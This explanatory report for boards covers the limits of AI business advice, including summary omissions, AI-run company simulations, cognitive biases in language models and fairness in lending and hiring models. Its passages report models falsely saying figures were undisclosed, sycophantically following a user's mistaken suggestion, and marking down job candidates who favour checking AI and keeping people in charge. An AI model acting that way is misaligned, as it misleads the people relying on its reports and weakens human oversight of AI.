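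The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the details that qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts from the filing. The missing context therefore explains a good part of the problem.

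Telling the model to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point reduced the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length. The share fell to 19.5% when an AI agent compared summaries by two different models, checked their disagreements against the filing and chose the better one. Larger models and longer summaries would probably do better still. The study did not test summaries written by people, which also leave things out, or whether human readers would have changed their minds.

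Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that AI summaries of scientific studies often omit details that limit the scope of a conclusion and so overgeneralise it. In a company's papers, "sales rose in the two regions where we ran the trial" might become "the trial raised sales". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes both faults in its list of ten kinds of error in AI summaries of financial texts, along with facts attached to the wrong company, omitted negatives and invented causes.

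Researchers have studied omissions more closely in medicine than in business, because hospitals use AI to draft patient records on a large scale. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in AI summaries of those records. The usual safeguard is to have a second language model compare the draft with its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that such checkers are much better at verifying what a note contains than at noticing what is missing. A company that has one AI system check another's summary of a contract may therefore catch incorrect figures but fail to notice that a clause was left out.

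Lin and colleagues got better results by training a detector on summaries that clinicians had written before language models were widely used. The detector learned which kinds of information doctors chose to include and could then flag when it was missing, at a cost of between 3 and 13 cents per summary. A lender with thousands of old credit memos might be able to do the same. For a merger, the closest substitute is probably to list, before anyone reads the summary, the points that could change the decision, such as change-of-ownership clauses, pending lawsuits and dependence on a single customer.

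AI systems can also report that information is missing when it is not. In the memos that Luo and colleagues studied, the GPT-5.5 system stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. Its memo on the retailer Home Depot listed growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A director who reads such a claim might draw the wrong conclusion about the company's management.

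### Combining information into decisions

An adviser may have all the relevant facts and still put them together badly. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on US company filings, has a separate category for answers that ignore conflicting figures or fail to connect related evidence. Spreadsheets are difficult for the same reason. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports a top score of 38.3%, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on a test of whether models can follow the evidence across a workbook, such as a company's financial model.

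Researchers also test this ability by having AI systems run simulated companies, where each decision depends on many pieces of information and the outcome is measurable. One early and widely reported experiment took place at the University of Cambridge between February and July 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes how 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o played a game based on real data from the car industry. heise online's *AI as boss* adds that each round covered one financial year and had more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. Players had to increase the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board.

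GPT-4o did better than the human players on most measures, including profit and market share. But it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic, and Entrepreneur reports that the virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the human players. Those players were university students and senior executives at a South Asian bank, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), although press coverage described the game as a contest between AI and human chief executives. One of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, points out that real executives face shifting problems that nobody has defined for them, often with poor data.

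Newer simulations are closer to those conditions and have been hard for models. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an AI agent runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. It can query a database of 19 tables covering orders, subscriptions, support requests and so on, but it has to infer from the data how satisfied customers are and what they would pay. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products and the economy changes.

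Sixteen models made three attempts each. Only three finished their best attempt with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million). GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in both its other attempts, and Claude Fable 5 in one. A simple rule finished with $15.8 million. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use.

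The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose that rule after trying different versions of it in the simulation. Still, the test shows that access to a company's entire database is not enough. The better models worked out from the records which advertising channel suited which customers, and they forecast their own cash more accurately. No people took part, so the test doesn't show that a human manager would have done better.

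Results from other simulations are similar. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models act as a company's finance chief for 132 simulated months, with the dates disguised to keep the models from recalling real events. Each month the model could close the books to get an accurate picture of the finances, try to raise money, or do nothing. Only 16% of the runs reached the end without running out of cash, and one model easily beat another more than forty times its size. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where eight AI chief executives compete in the same market, most lost money on average.

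Boards also have to make decisions when their advisers disagree. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to divide a company's capital between its businesses after receiving conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom had some private information. The models nearly always kept to the budget rules, but they were much worse at judging how bold to be, and sometimes adopted one executive's view or defaulted to a cautious plan. The models that engaged most with the disagreement tended to make the least decisive plans. All five were small or fairly old, so stronger models may well do better.

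### What the model never sees

An AI system's knowledge comes from the documents a user supplies and from its training data, and either can have large gaps. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, show how gaps in training data affect advice. They asked two language models, the American ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1, to write a short description of the business of each of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and to predict its share price and earnings per share about six months ahead. The models received only each company's name and stock code and were told not to look anything up.

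ChatGPT was consistently more optimistic than DeepSeek. Its price predictions were 2.4 yuan higher on average, about 12.5% of the average actual price, and its descriptions were more positive. Its errors were also 12% larger on prices and 68% larger on earnings. But DeepSeek was unreliable too. Its price predictions were off by nearly 9 yuan on average, for shares that averaged about 19 yuan.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to news missing from the US press. Between mid-2022 and mid-2024, the average company in the sample appeared in about 27 articles in the Chinese financial press but fewer than two in the US press, and much of the missing coverage was negative. When the researchers gave both models summaries of the Chinese articles, the difference disappeared. The models also did not differ significantly on US companies or on invented companies with Chinese-sounding names,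 which suggests that ChatGPT was not simply more favourable to anything Chinese. Asking the question in another language did not remove the bias.

A company cannot correct this bias as easily as the retailer in the earlier example could correct its coat forecasts. ChatGPT was too optimistic about companies when their bad news had stayed in China, and relatively pessimistic when their good news had stayed there. A user who does not know what is missing from the training data cannot tell whether the advice is biased towards optimism or pessimism. Newer models that search the web may have smaller gaps in their information, provided they find and use local sources. A company considering a foreign acquisition would be sensible to supply local-language news and filings, and to put the same question to a model developed in that country.

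Other information is not in any document. A director may know that a major customer stays only because of one salesperson, or may notice the finance chief hesitate before answering a question. Recording board meetings would give an AI system more information, but Pantelides of Board Intelligence told Stern that opponents in a lawsuit could obtain the recordings and use them against directors. Company secretaries deliberately leave some remarks out of the minutes, so an AI system that reads all the minutes will still miss part of the discussion.

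Executives choose what goes into the board pack, so they also control much of the information the model receives. The model may detect that two sales forecasts far apart in the pack contradict each other, but it cannot find a consultant's report advising against a deal if nobody uploaded it. Its analysis may also look thorough enough that directors stop asking what else exists.

Agreement between an AI system and a board can be weak evidence that the board is right if both relied on the same information. INSEAD Knowledge describes a Finnish chair who had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations matched the board's, which made the directors more confident in their strategy. But if ChatGPT had only the material from the retreat, it lacked the same information that the board lacked. A better test would have been to give it sources that the executives had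 not selected, such as customer complaints, analysts' reports or competitors' filings.

Executives with their own AI advisers may tell their boards less, according to an economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026). A chief executive who asks the board for help with a difficult problem reveals that he or she could not solve it alone, which raises the risk of dismissal. AI offers help privately and at almost no cost, so the chief executive has less reason to go to the board, and the directors learn less about the company. In the model, shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board that monitors less closely, so that the chief executive will keep sharing information.

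This conflicts with Jørgensen's argument that AI narrows the gap between directors and management. Ferreira and Li find that directors' own use of AI offsets part of the effect, but AI would have to help directors considerably more than it helps chief executives to reverse it. Their result follows from assumptions about how executives behave, and nobody has yet tested it on real companies. A chair can still guard against the danger by asking executives which problems they have taken to an AI system and what they have told it but not the board.

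## Errors of reasoning in AI business advice

Managers often keep funding failing projects because they have already spent so much on them, and in negotiations they tend to shift their estimates towards the first number mentioned. Psychologists call such errors cognitive biases. In tests, language models make some of the same errors as managers, and others that people seldom make, although advocates such as McEnteggart say that AI removes bias.

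Language models learn from text that contains people's faulty reasoning as well as their knowledge. Developers' further training can then reduce a model's biases or add to them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites one study in which intuitive errors made by early models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which further training introduced biases that the original model lacked.

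### How much to order before demand is known

Errors are easiest to measure in a problem with an exact answer. The newsvendor problem takes its name from a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. A retailer ordering winter coats has the same problem. Suppose each coat costs *c*, sells for *p* and is worthless after the season. Ordering one more coat costs *c* for certain, but it brings in *p* only if demand is high enough to sell it. The retailer should therefore increase the order *q* until the expected income from one more coat falls to its cost:

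*p* × P(demand > *q*) = *c*

Rearranging this gives the rule for the best order:

P(demand ≤ *q*) = (*p* − *c*) ÷ *p*

If a coat sells for 12 and costs 3, the profit is 75% of the price, so the retailer should order enough to cover demand 75% of the time. When demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, that means 225 coats. If the cost rises to 9, the profit falls to 25% of the price and the best order falls to 75 coats.

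People typically order too few units when the profit margin is high and too many when it is low, because they stay too close to average demand. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested whether three language models do the same, using the prices above. Each model placed orders for 15 rounds and received the actual demand and its profit after each one. The study repeated this with ten sequences of demand and compared the results with a well-known experiment on people, published in 2000. The profits in the table are calculated from the rule for a seller who always orders the average quantity.

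| | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 979 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −61 |
| Llama-8B | 148 | 897 | 158 | −22 |

At the high margin, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about as well as people, and the error cost them little. At the low margin, all three models ordered so much that they would lose money on average, while people would still make a small profit. GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount whether a unit cost 3 or 9.

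The models also chased recent demand. Demand was random in every round, so one round's figure didn't help predict the next. After their largest forecasting errors, people moved their orders towards the latest demand in 17–38% of cases, compared with 86–93% for GPT-4 and 83–100% for GPT-4o. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, and gave balancing profit and risk as the reason. Part of the gap probably arises because people often leave an order unchanged, whereas a model that generates each answer afresh seldom repeats the same number. When people did change their orders after a large error, they too mostly moved towards the latest demand.

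Liu and colleagues then put the rule itself in the prompt. GPT-4o now ordered almost exactly the right amount, but GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right answer and then adjusted it to allow for risk. The researchers call this a "paradox of intelligence", in which the more sophisticated model's reasoning leads it to the wrong answer. That interpretation is doubtful, because GPT-4 is the older of the two, and GPT-4o may just be better at following a rule. All three models are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the models of late 2026, which may well apply the rule without being given it. Either way, a company can calculate the order in a spreadsheet once someone has estimated demand.

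### Familiar biases across many models

Most management decisions have no formula for the right answer. Researchers can still test a model for bias by describing a situation in which people tend to make a particular error and checking whether the model makes it too. The largest such study, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025), collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. Its 220 scenarios, written with psychologists, cover eight biases. One is anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. Another is overattribution, blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, as when an interviewer rejects a well-qualified but irritable candidate without asking whether something is wrong.

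Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with the bias being tested. The rate for a single model could also vary widely from one bias to another. Microsoft's phi-4 gave the biased answer about 1% of the time in tests of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but 51% of the time in tests of overattribution.

More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but worsened overattribution by up to 8.8%. Models with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to be less biased. How much less is unclear, because Knipper and colleagues describe 39.5% in one place as the share of cases in which size helped and in another as the largest reduction in bias.

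The headline range probably overstates the problem, since some answers that count as biased are defensible. In one of the paper's illustrations, it counts as bias to take 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average. A cautious person might reasonably do so, much as a company short of cash might settle a lawsuit it would probably win. In another, it counts as bias to guess that the person in a shirt and dress trousers is the therapist and the one in overalls is the electrician, although clothes are evidence of someone's job.

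Kraishan avoided most of this difficulty by comparing a model's answers to two versions of the same management decision that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number or whether the text described an outcome as a gain or a loss. If the answer changes, the model has made an error. The October 2026 study put 30 such decisions to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and covered six biases.

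Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people, and it was strong. For four of the others, all seven models leaned the opposite way on average. With five scenarios for each bias, however, only the reversal for framing (whether a choice is worded as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable. One of the four was escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep backing a losing project. A manager who assumes an AI adviser is too attached to past spending, and corrects for it, might therefore make the advice worse.

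In Kraishan's tests, models that reason at length before answering were no less biased than comparable models that answered at once, although developers present them as more careful. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help either. Other evidence is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, and one in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor. It also cites a comparison of how often GPT-5 and people judged two things together to be likelier than one of them alone, a classic probability error. GPT-5 made the error in 18.8% of its judgements and people in 58.5%.

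The newest models have so far been tested on a somewhat different task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (November 2026) had ten models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, search small collections of fictional documents for the answer to a question. They listed the same search results in two orders. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first, GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer 45.5 percentage points more often, and Opus 5 26 points more often. The effect was clear in every model except Fable 5, for which too many responses were missing to tell.

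When the researchers instead put all the evidence in the prompt, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The agents in the search test could run a search or open a document only three times in total, so the result may exaggerate how much order matters in longer research. Still, a company that asks an agent to investigate a supplier would be wise to put the most important documents in the prompt.

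Earlier work had a similar effect on agents' decisions. The researchers gave some agents a record of ten steps along an unproductive line of search, and gave others an equally long but neutral record. With the unproductive record, Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to change its approach, and the Chinese model Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely. This resembles the sunk-cost error that managers make. However, the effect did not depend on whether the record described the earlier work as the agent's own or someone else's, so pride is an unlikely explanation.

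A mistaken suggestion from the user reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, largely because the model then stopped finding the documents that contradicted the suggestion, but it did not reduce Opus 5's accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior here is close to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the person asking.

### Forecasts that follow the trend too far

Investors tend to expect shares that have risen recently to go on rising. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o does the same. They used 1,283 contests from a website where people had ranked ten shares by expected performance over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same shares using each one's returns for the previous 12 weeks, without the company's name.

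Like the human contestants, the model gave most weight to the latest returns. But share prices tend to reverse over periods this short, so the shares GPT-4o ranked highly went on to do slightly worse on average than the others. The same thing happened when the researchers relabelled the numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, which suggests that a company asking for a forecast of its own results could get the same error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced similar patterns in forecasts of the whole US stock market.

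GPT-4o also overstated the certainty of its forecasts. In each of 500 cases, it received ten years of monthly returns on one share, forecast the next month's return and gave a range that should contain the actual figure 80% of the time. The range contained it only about 69% of the time. Cutting off the highest and lowest tenths of the past returns gave a range that contained it 78% of the time. The model's forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with an average return of 1.38% in the data it had received and an actual average of 1.12%.

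Chen and colleagues note that surveys of finance chiefs have found far more extreme overconfidence about market returns than the model's. For a company, though, the relevant alternative may be the simple historical range, which is free and was more accurate here. The study also tested an older model reading a column of figures on its own. Specialised forecasting systems, which look up base rates and combine several models' forecasts, should be less prone to this kind of error.

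### Strategy advice that would suit any company

Errors are harder to detect in strategy, where a well-argued answer can have little to do with the company that asked. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested whether AI advice varied with the circumstances, and published the results in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that they gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a series of either-or choices in 15,000 simulations, such as whether a company should pursue long-term or short-term growth, or whether it should use technology to replace workers or to help them do their jobs (augmentation).

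The seven models usually chose the same side, though their choices should have varied if they had been responding to each company's situation. They leaned towards long-term strategies and augmentation, and tended to treat commoditisation (selling a standard product that competes mainly on price) as outdated. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina defines “trendslop” as AI's tendency to choose fashionable ideas over reasoned solutions.

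Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change the preference. IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that recommendations were nearly identical regardless of the industry, the context or the amount of detail. The researchers attribute this to the training data, where words such as "augmentation" appear mostly in approving passages and words such as "commoditisation" mostly in disapproving ones.

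A preference for long-term growth may be right for most companies, but it becomes an error when the model recommends such growth to a company with four months' cash left. Forcing a choice between two options also rules out the mixed strategies that a good adviser might propose, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study using models from late 2026.

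A director can run a rough version of the test in a few minutes. If a model advises a company to move upmarket, the director can describe a company in the opposite position, with low costs, a weak brand and customers who care mostly about price, and ask again. If the advice stays the same, it probably had little to do with the first company's circumstances. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina still consider the models useful for suggesting alternatives and finding blind spots, provided users know the models' biases and challenge them.

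### When competitors take the same advice

Advice that would make money for one company can lose money when several follow it. Suppose a new market will generate $60 million a year in profit, before each entrant's fixed costs of $15 million. A company that enters alone makes $45 million. If five companies consult similar models, all enter and split the profit equally, each receives $12 million and loses $3 million after fixed costs, even without a price war. The advice can fail this way even if the model estimates the market accurately, because it doesn't account for other companies acting on the same advice.

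Chu and Hou (2026) found a similar effect in *Incumbent Advantage*, which simulated competition between skincare brands that wanted AI systems to recommend their products. A brand that adapted its marketing text to the AI systems gained 0.802 on the researchers' index when its rivals did not adapt, but only 0.007 when every brand did. A brand that did not adapt while its rivals did received no recommendations. Companies in this position have to follow the common strategy just to keep up.

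Companies that rely on the same model also share its mistakes. If planners at five retailers independently misjudge demand for coats, some will order too many and others too few. If all five rely on the same model and it overestimates demand, they will all order too many, hold clearance sales in the same month and push down one another's prices.

Some advice, such as fixing a safety fault or collecting unpaid invoices faster, helps a company however many others follow it. Consultants have also sold similar strategies to competing clients for decades, and there is no good evidence yet that AI has made companies in any industry more alike. The danger of following the same advice as rivals is greatest when a company is deciding which markets to enter and how to stand out. For those decisions, a board could treat the model's standard answer as a prediction of the advice its competitors are getting,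 and then ask what knowledge or abilities the company has that they lack.

### A preference for AI

Language models tend to recommend AI, a bias that matters for the many boards now deciding how much to invest in it. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of start-up ideas, but in only 41% of the investment lists.

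AI may deserve a place on many such lists, especially as the questions asked what was best "right now". The researchers' salary test is more convincing because it has a benchmark. They paired AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs in US government records, where the AI jobs paid 2.7% more. When they swapped only the job titles, the AI title raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. So the models exaggerated a real difference. A board that asks a model to value an AI start-up, or to compare an AI project with a new warehouse, should allow for the possibility of a similar exaggeration, although the study did not test valuations.

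Models can also favour people who trust AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the personal statements in 566 CVs to express different attitudes to AI, without changing the qualifications. Seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then chose between the versions. All seven marked down candidates who stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge, even when the alternative did not mention AI. Openly trusting AI did not always help, though, and some models preferred a neutral attitude. Qualifications limited the effect in more realistic comparisons between different candidates.

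The researchers also simulated what might happen if such people reached the board. A board of AI-trusting members, all played by GPT-4o, approved 86.5% of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9% for a sceptical board. Both boards approved 97.5% of sound proposals. This is weak evidence about real directors, since the researchers instructed the simulated members to be trusting or sceptical. But it suggests that companies that screen senior candidates with AI have a reason to check whether the screening filters out the people most likely to question AI's advice.

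### Whether these errors can be corrected

Defenders of AI advice can reply that its errors can at least be measured. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, but a chief executive would remember the earlier versions. Once a company knows about an error, it can change the prompt, the model or the way it uses the answer.

Newer models avoid some of these errors. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which eight models saw the past predictions of a human expert and an algorithm, one of which had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When asked to bet on one of them, most of the models chose the algorithm too often, even when the expert was clearly better. In a repeat of the test in January 2026, newer models, including GPT-5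 and Claude 4.5, mostly bet on the better predictor. But the older models had said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, while the newer ones more often gave algorithms the higher trust rating. A correction designed for an older model's bias could therefore skew a newer model's advice in the wrong direction.

Changes to the prompt have helped less consistently. Supplying the formula almost eliminated GPT-4o's errors on the newsvendor problem, and Mao and colleagues reduced the bias in CV screening by telling models to judge merit separately from attitudes to AI. The best of several prompts that Chen and colleagues tried cut GPT-4o's tendency to follow trends by only about 30%. Kraishan found that telling a model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, although with so few scenarios this could be due to chance. In some of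 Xiao and Yu's tests, telling agents to look for opposing evidence led them to open more of it but answer less accurately.

The reply therefore holds best for advice that a company uses repeatedly and can compare with results, such as stock orders or sales forecasts. For such advice, the company can subtract a consistent error or leave the calculation to a formula. It can do neither for a one-off choice, such as whether to enter a market, but it can still check whether the recommendation changes when an irrelevant detail changes, and whether it stays the same when an important fact changes.

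## Unfair treatment of people in hiring and lending models

A model that scores job applicants or borrowers can treat a group unfairly, but so can the employees it replaces. In lending, automation has reduced unfair discrimination where employees had a lot of discretion, but has made less difference where strict rules already limited them. In hiring, the effect depends heavily on how a company builds the model.

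### Lending by people and by algorithm

The clearest evidence that automation can help comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent US small businesses more than $800 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their size as a percentage of payroll, so lenders had no financial reason to avoid risky borrowers. They still had to choose whom to serve because they received at least a hundred times as many applications as usual.

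In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied smaller banks that handed their loan processing to a software company during the Paycheck Protection Program. Before automating, these banks made 4.4% of their loans to Black-owned businesses. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate. Part of the increase came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but 4.3 points remained after the researchers controlled for differences between the loans and the firms.

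They also examined about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had distributed among lenders almost at random. Traditional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to a Black-owned firm than to other firms, a relative gap of about 12%. Fintech lenders, which work online and automate most of the process, had no gap. Automation also made a bigger difference in places with more racial hostility, so employees' prejudice was probably part of the problem.

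However, the software only processed applications and verified payroll figures. It did not predict who would repay, so the result may not apply to credit-scoring models. Two of the researchers also had ties to a company that sells document-processing software to lenders.

Mortgage lenders use algorithms to judge risk, but the benefit there is less clear. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers who posed the same credit risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. On loans sold to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at others. Fintech lenders had a smaller gap than other lenders on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly serves borrowers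 with small deposits and lower credit scores.

An early draft of the paper reported that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40% less. The published abstract does not include that general finding, so directors should be wary of sales material that quotes the figure.

Approvals show a similar pattern. Lenders rejected about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that credit scores, debts and the recommendations of automated systems that are not allowed to use race accounted for most of this gap. An unexplained gap of about 2 percentage points remained for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Facts missing from the data, such as applicants' savings, probably explain part of these gaps. A well-known study of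 lending in the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that the gap was smaller at fintech lenders. By then even traditional lenders started from an automated recommendation, and regulators watched them closely, so there may have been little prejudice left for further automation to remove. The study measured only whether lenders treated applicants with the same risk factors differently. A rule that applies to everyone, such as a minimum credit score, can still exclude more people from one group than another.

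### Two hiring models with opposite effects

Two hiring models trained on the same company's records can have very different effects. MIT Sloan describes a study by Li and colleagues of a large company that rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs. Only 10% of those who passed joined the company.

A conventional model uses past cases to predict which applicants are most likely to succeed, and selects those. The one the researchers built chose better candidates than the recruiters had, but only about 2% of those it chose were Black and fewer than 5% were Hispanic.

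Their alternative model also gave applicants extra points when its predictions were uncertain. If the company's records included few people with a similar background, the prediction for an applicant could be badly wrong in either direction, and the model rewarded the chance that the applicant was much better than predicted. Interviewing such people also produced data that improved later predictions. Of the applicants this model chose, 14% were Black and 10% were Hispanic, and the company would have hired 25% of all those chosen. Li told the school that the model was designed only to maximise quality, and that it favoured Black and Hispanic applicants because they were rarer in the data.

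The 25% is an estimate, because the company never interviewed many of the people the model would have chosen. It also measures whom the company's interviewers would have accepted, not who would have done the job well. If the interviewers were unfair, this measure would not show it.

### How a model becomes unfair

A model can be unfair without anyone intending it. Its developers choose the outcome it learns to predict (the target), the past cases it learns from, and the facts it uses about each case. Any of these choices can put a group at a disadvantage.

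The most direct way for a model to become unfair is to train it to predict past decisions that were unfair. Suppose a company trains a model to predict whom its managers would hire, and in the past they hired 30% of well-qualified men but only 20% of equally qualified women. A model that predicts the managers' choices accurately will give women lower scores than equally qualified men. Testing it against past decisions will not reveal the problem, because copying the managers' preferences makes it look more accurate. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting model with this fault. The model had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's".

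A target can also be a poor stand-in for what the organisation wants. The best-known example comes from health care, and Obermeyer and colleagues published it in 2019. US health systems used an algorithm to identify the sickest patients for extra help. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, because costs are easy to obtain from billing records. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for how sick they were, even though it predicted costs reasonably well. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those offered help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

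Employers face the same difficulty, because they rarely have a direct measure of how good an employee is. A model might instead predict managers' ratings, which can be unfair, or how long people stay, which can penalise a group whose members leave because the company treats them badly.

Deleting race, sex and age from the data does not prevent unfair treatment, because other variables can reveal these traits. A graduation year reveals an applicant's approximate age, and a postcode can be a strong clue to race. A model can combine several weak clues without anyone noticing. But some revealing variables are also legitimate predictors. Income, for instance, differs between groups but also affects whether a borrower can repay. US fair-lending law, as Bartlett and colleagues summarise it, prohibits decisions that put minority borrowers at a disadvantage because of characteristics unrelated to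 creditworthiness. A lender therefore needs evidence of what each revealing variable adds to the prediction of repayment.

### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

Even with a good target and suitable variables, a model can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Suppose a lender's model flags applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 10% of applicants would default, and in group B 20% would. In each group, the model flags 60% of the applicants who would default, and half of the people it flags would default.

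| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Good borrowers wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 15% |

The lender can truthfully say that flagged borrowers default at the same rate in both groups, and that the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But a borrower who would repay is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A.

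This follows from an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, in work on models that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Let *p* be the base rate of default in a group, *c* the share of defaulters the model catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who really would default. Then:

share of good borrowers wrongly flagged = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × *c*

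In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *c* × *p* × *N* defaulters. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* good borrowers, which is one when half of those flagged would default. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the (1 − *p*) × *N* good borrowers gives the formula. The share of good borrowers wrongly flagged is (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7% in group A and (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 1 × 0.6 = 15% in group B.

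If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the shares of good borrowers wrongly flagged must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or catches nobody. A better model narrows the gap. If 80% of flagged people would default, rather than 50%, the model would wrongly flag 1.7% of good borrowers in group A and 3.8% in group B.

The lender could flag fewer people in group B until the shares matched, but it would then miss more of that group's defaulters. It could instead flag more people in group A, but that would hurt good borrowers in that group without helping anyone in group B. In US mortgage lending, separate cut-offs by race would conflict with the Fair Housing Act, which since 1968 has prohibited lenders from treating otherwise identical applicants differently by race. The lender would usually have to look for a different model, or a different cut-off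 for everyone, that reduced the gap.

Some people instead call a model fair only if it flags the same share of each group. This model flags 12% of group A and 24% of group B. Equalising those figures would ignore a real difference in default rates, although that difference may result from earlier discrimination, for example in employment.

A board therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and the choice should depend on what happens to the people the model flags. If the lender refuses them a loan, each mistake seriously harms someone who would have repaid, which is a good reason to focus on the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged. If a flag only leads to a phone call to check the applicant's income, it may matter more that flags are equally reliable in both groups. The board should also decide, before it sees the results, how large a gap between the groups it will accept. Otherwise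 management can probably find some measure by which the model looks fair.

### Language models as recruiters

Employers also use language models to screen CVs. These models may not have learned from any employer's past decisions, but their training can still lead them to favour some groups.

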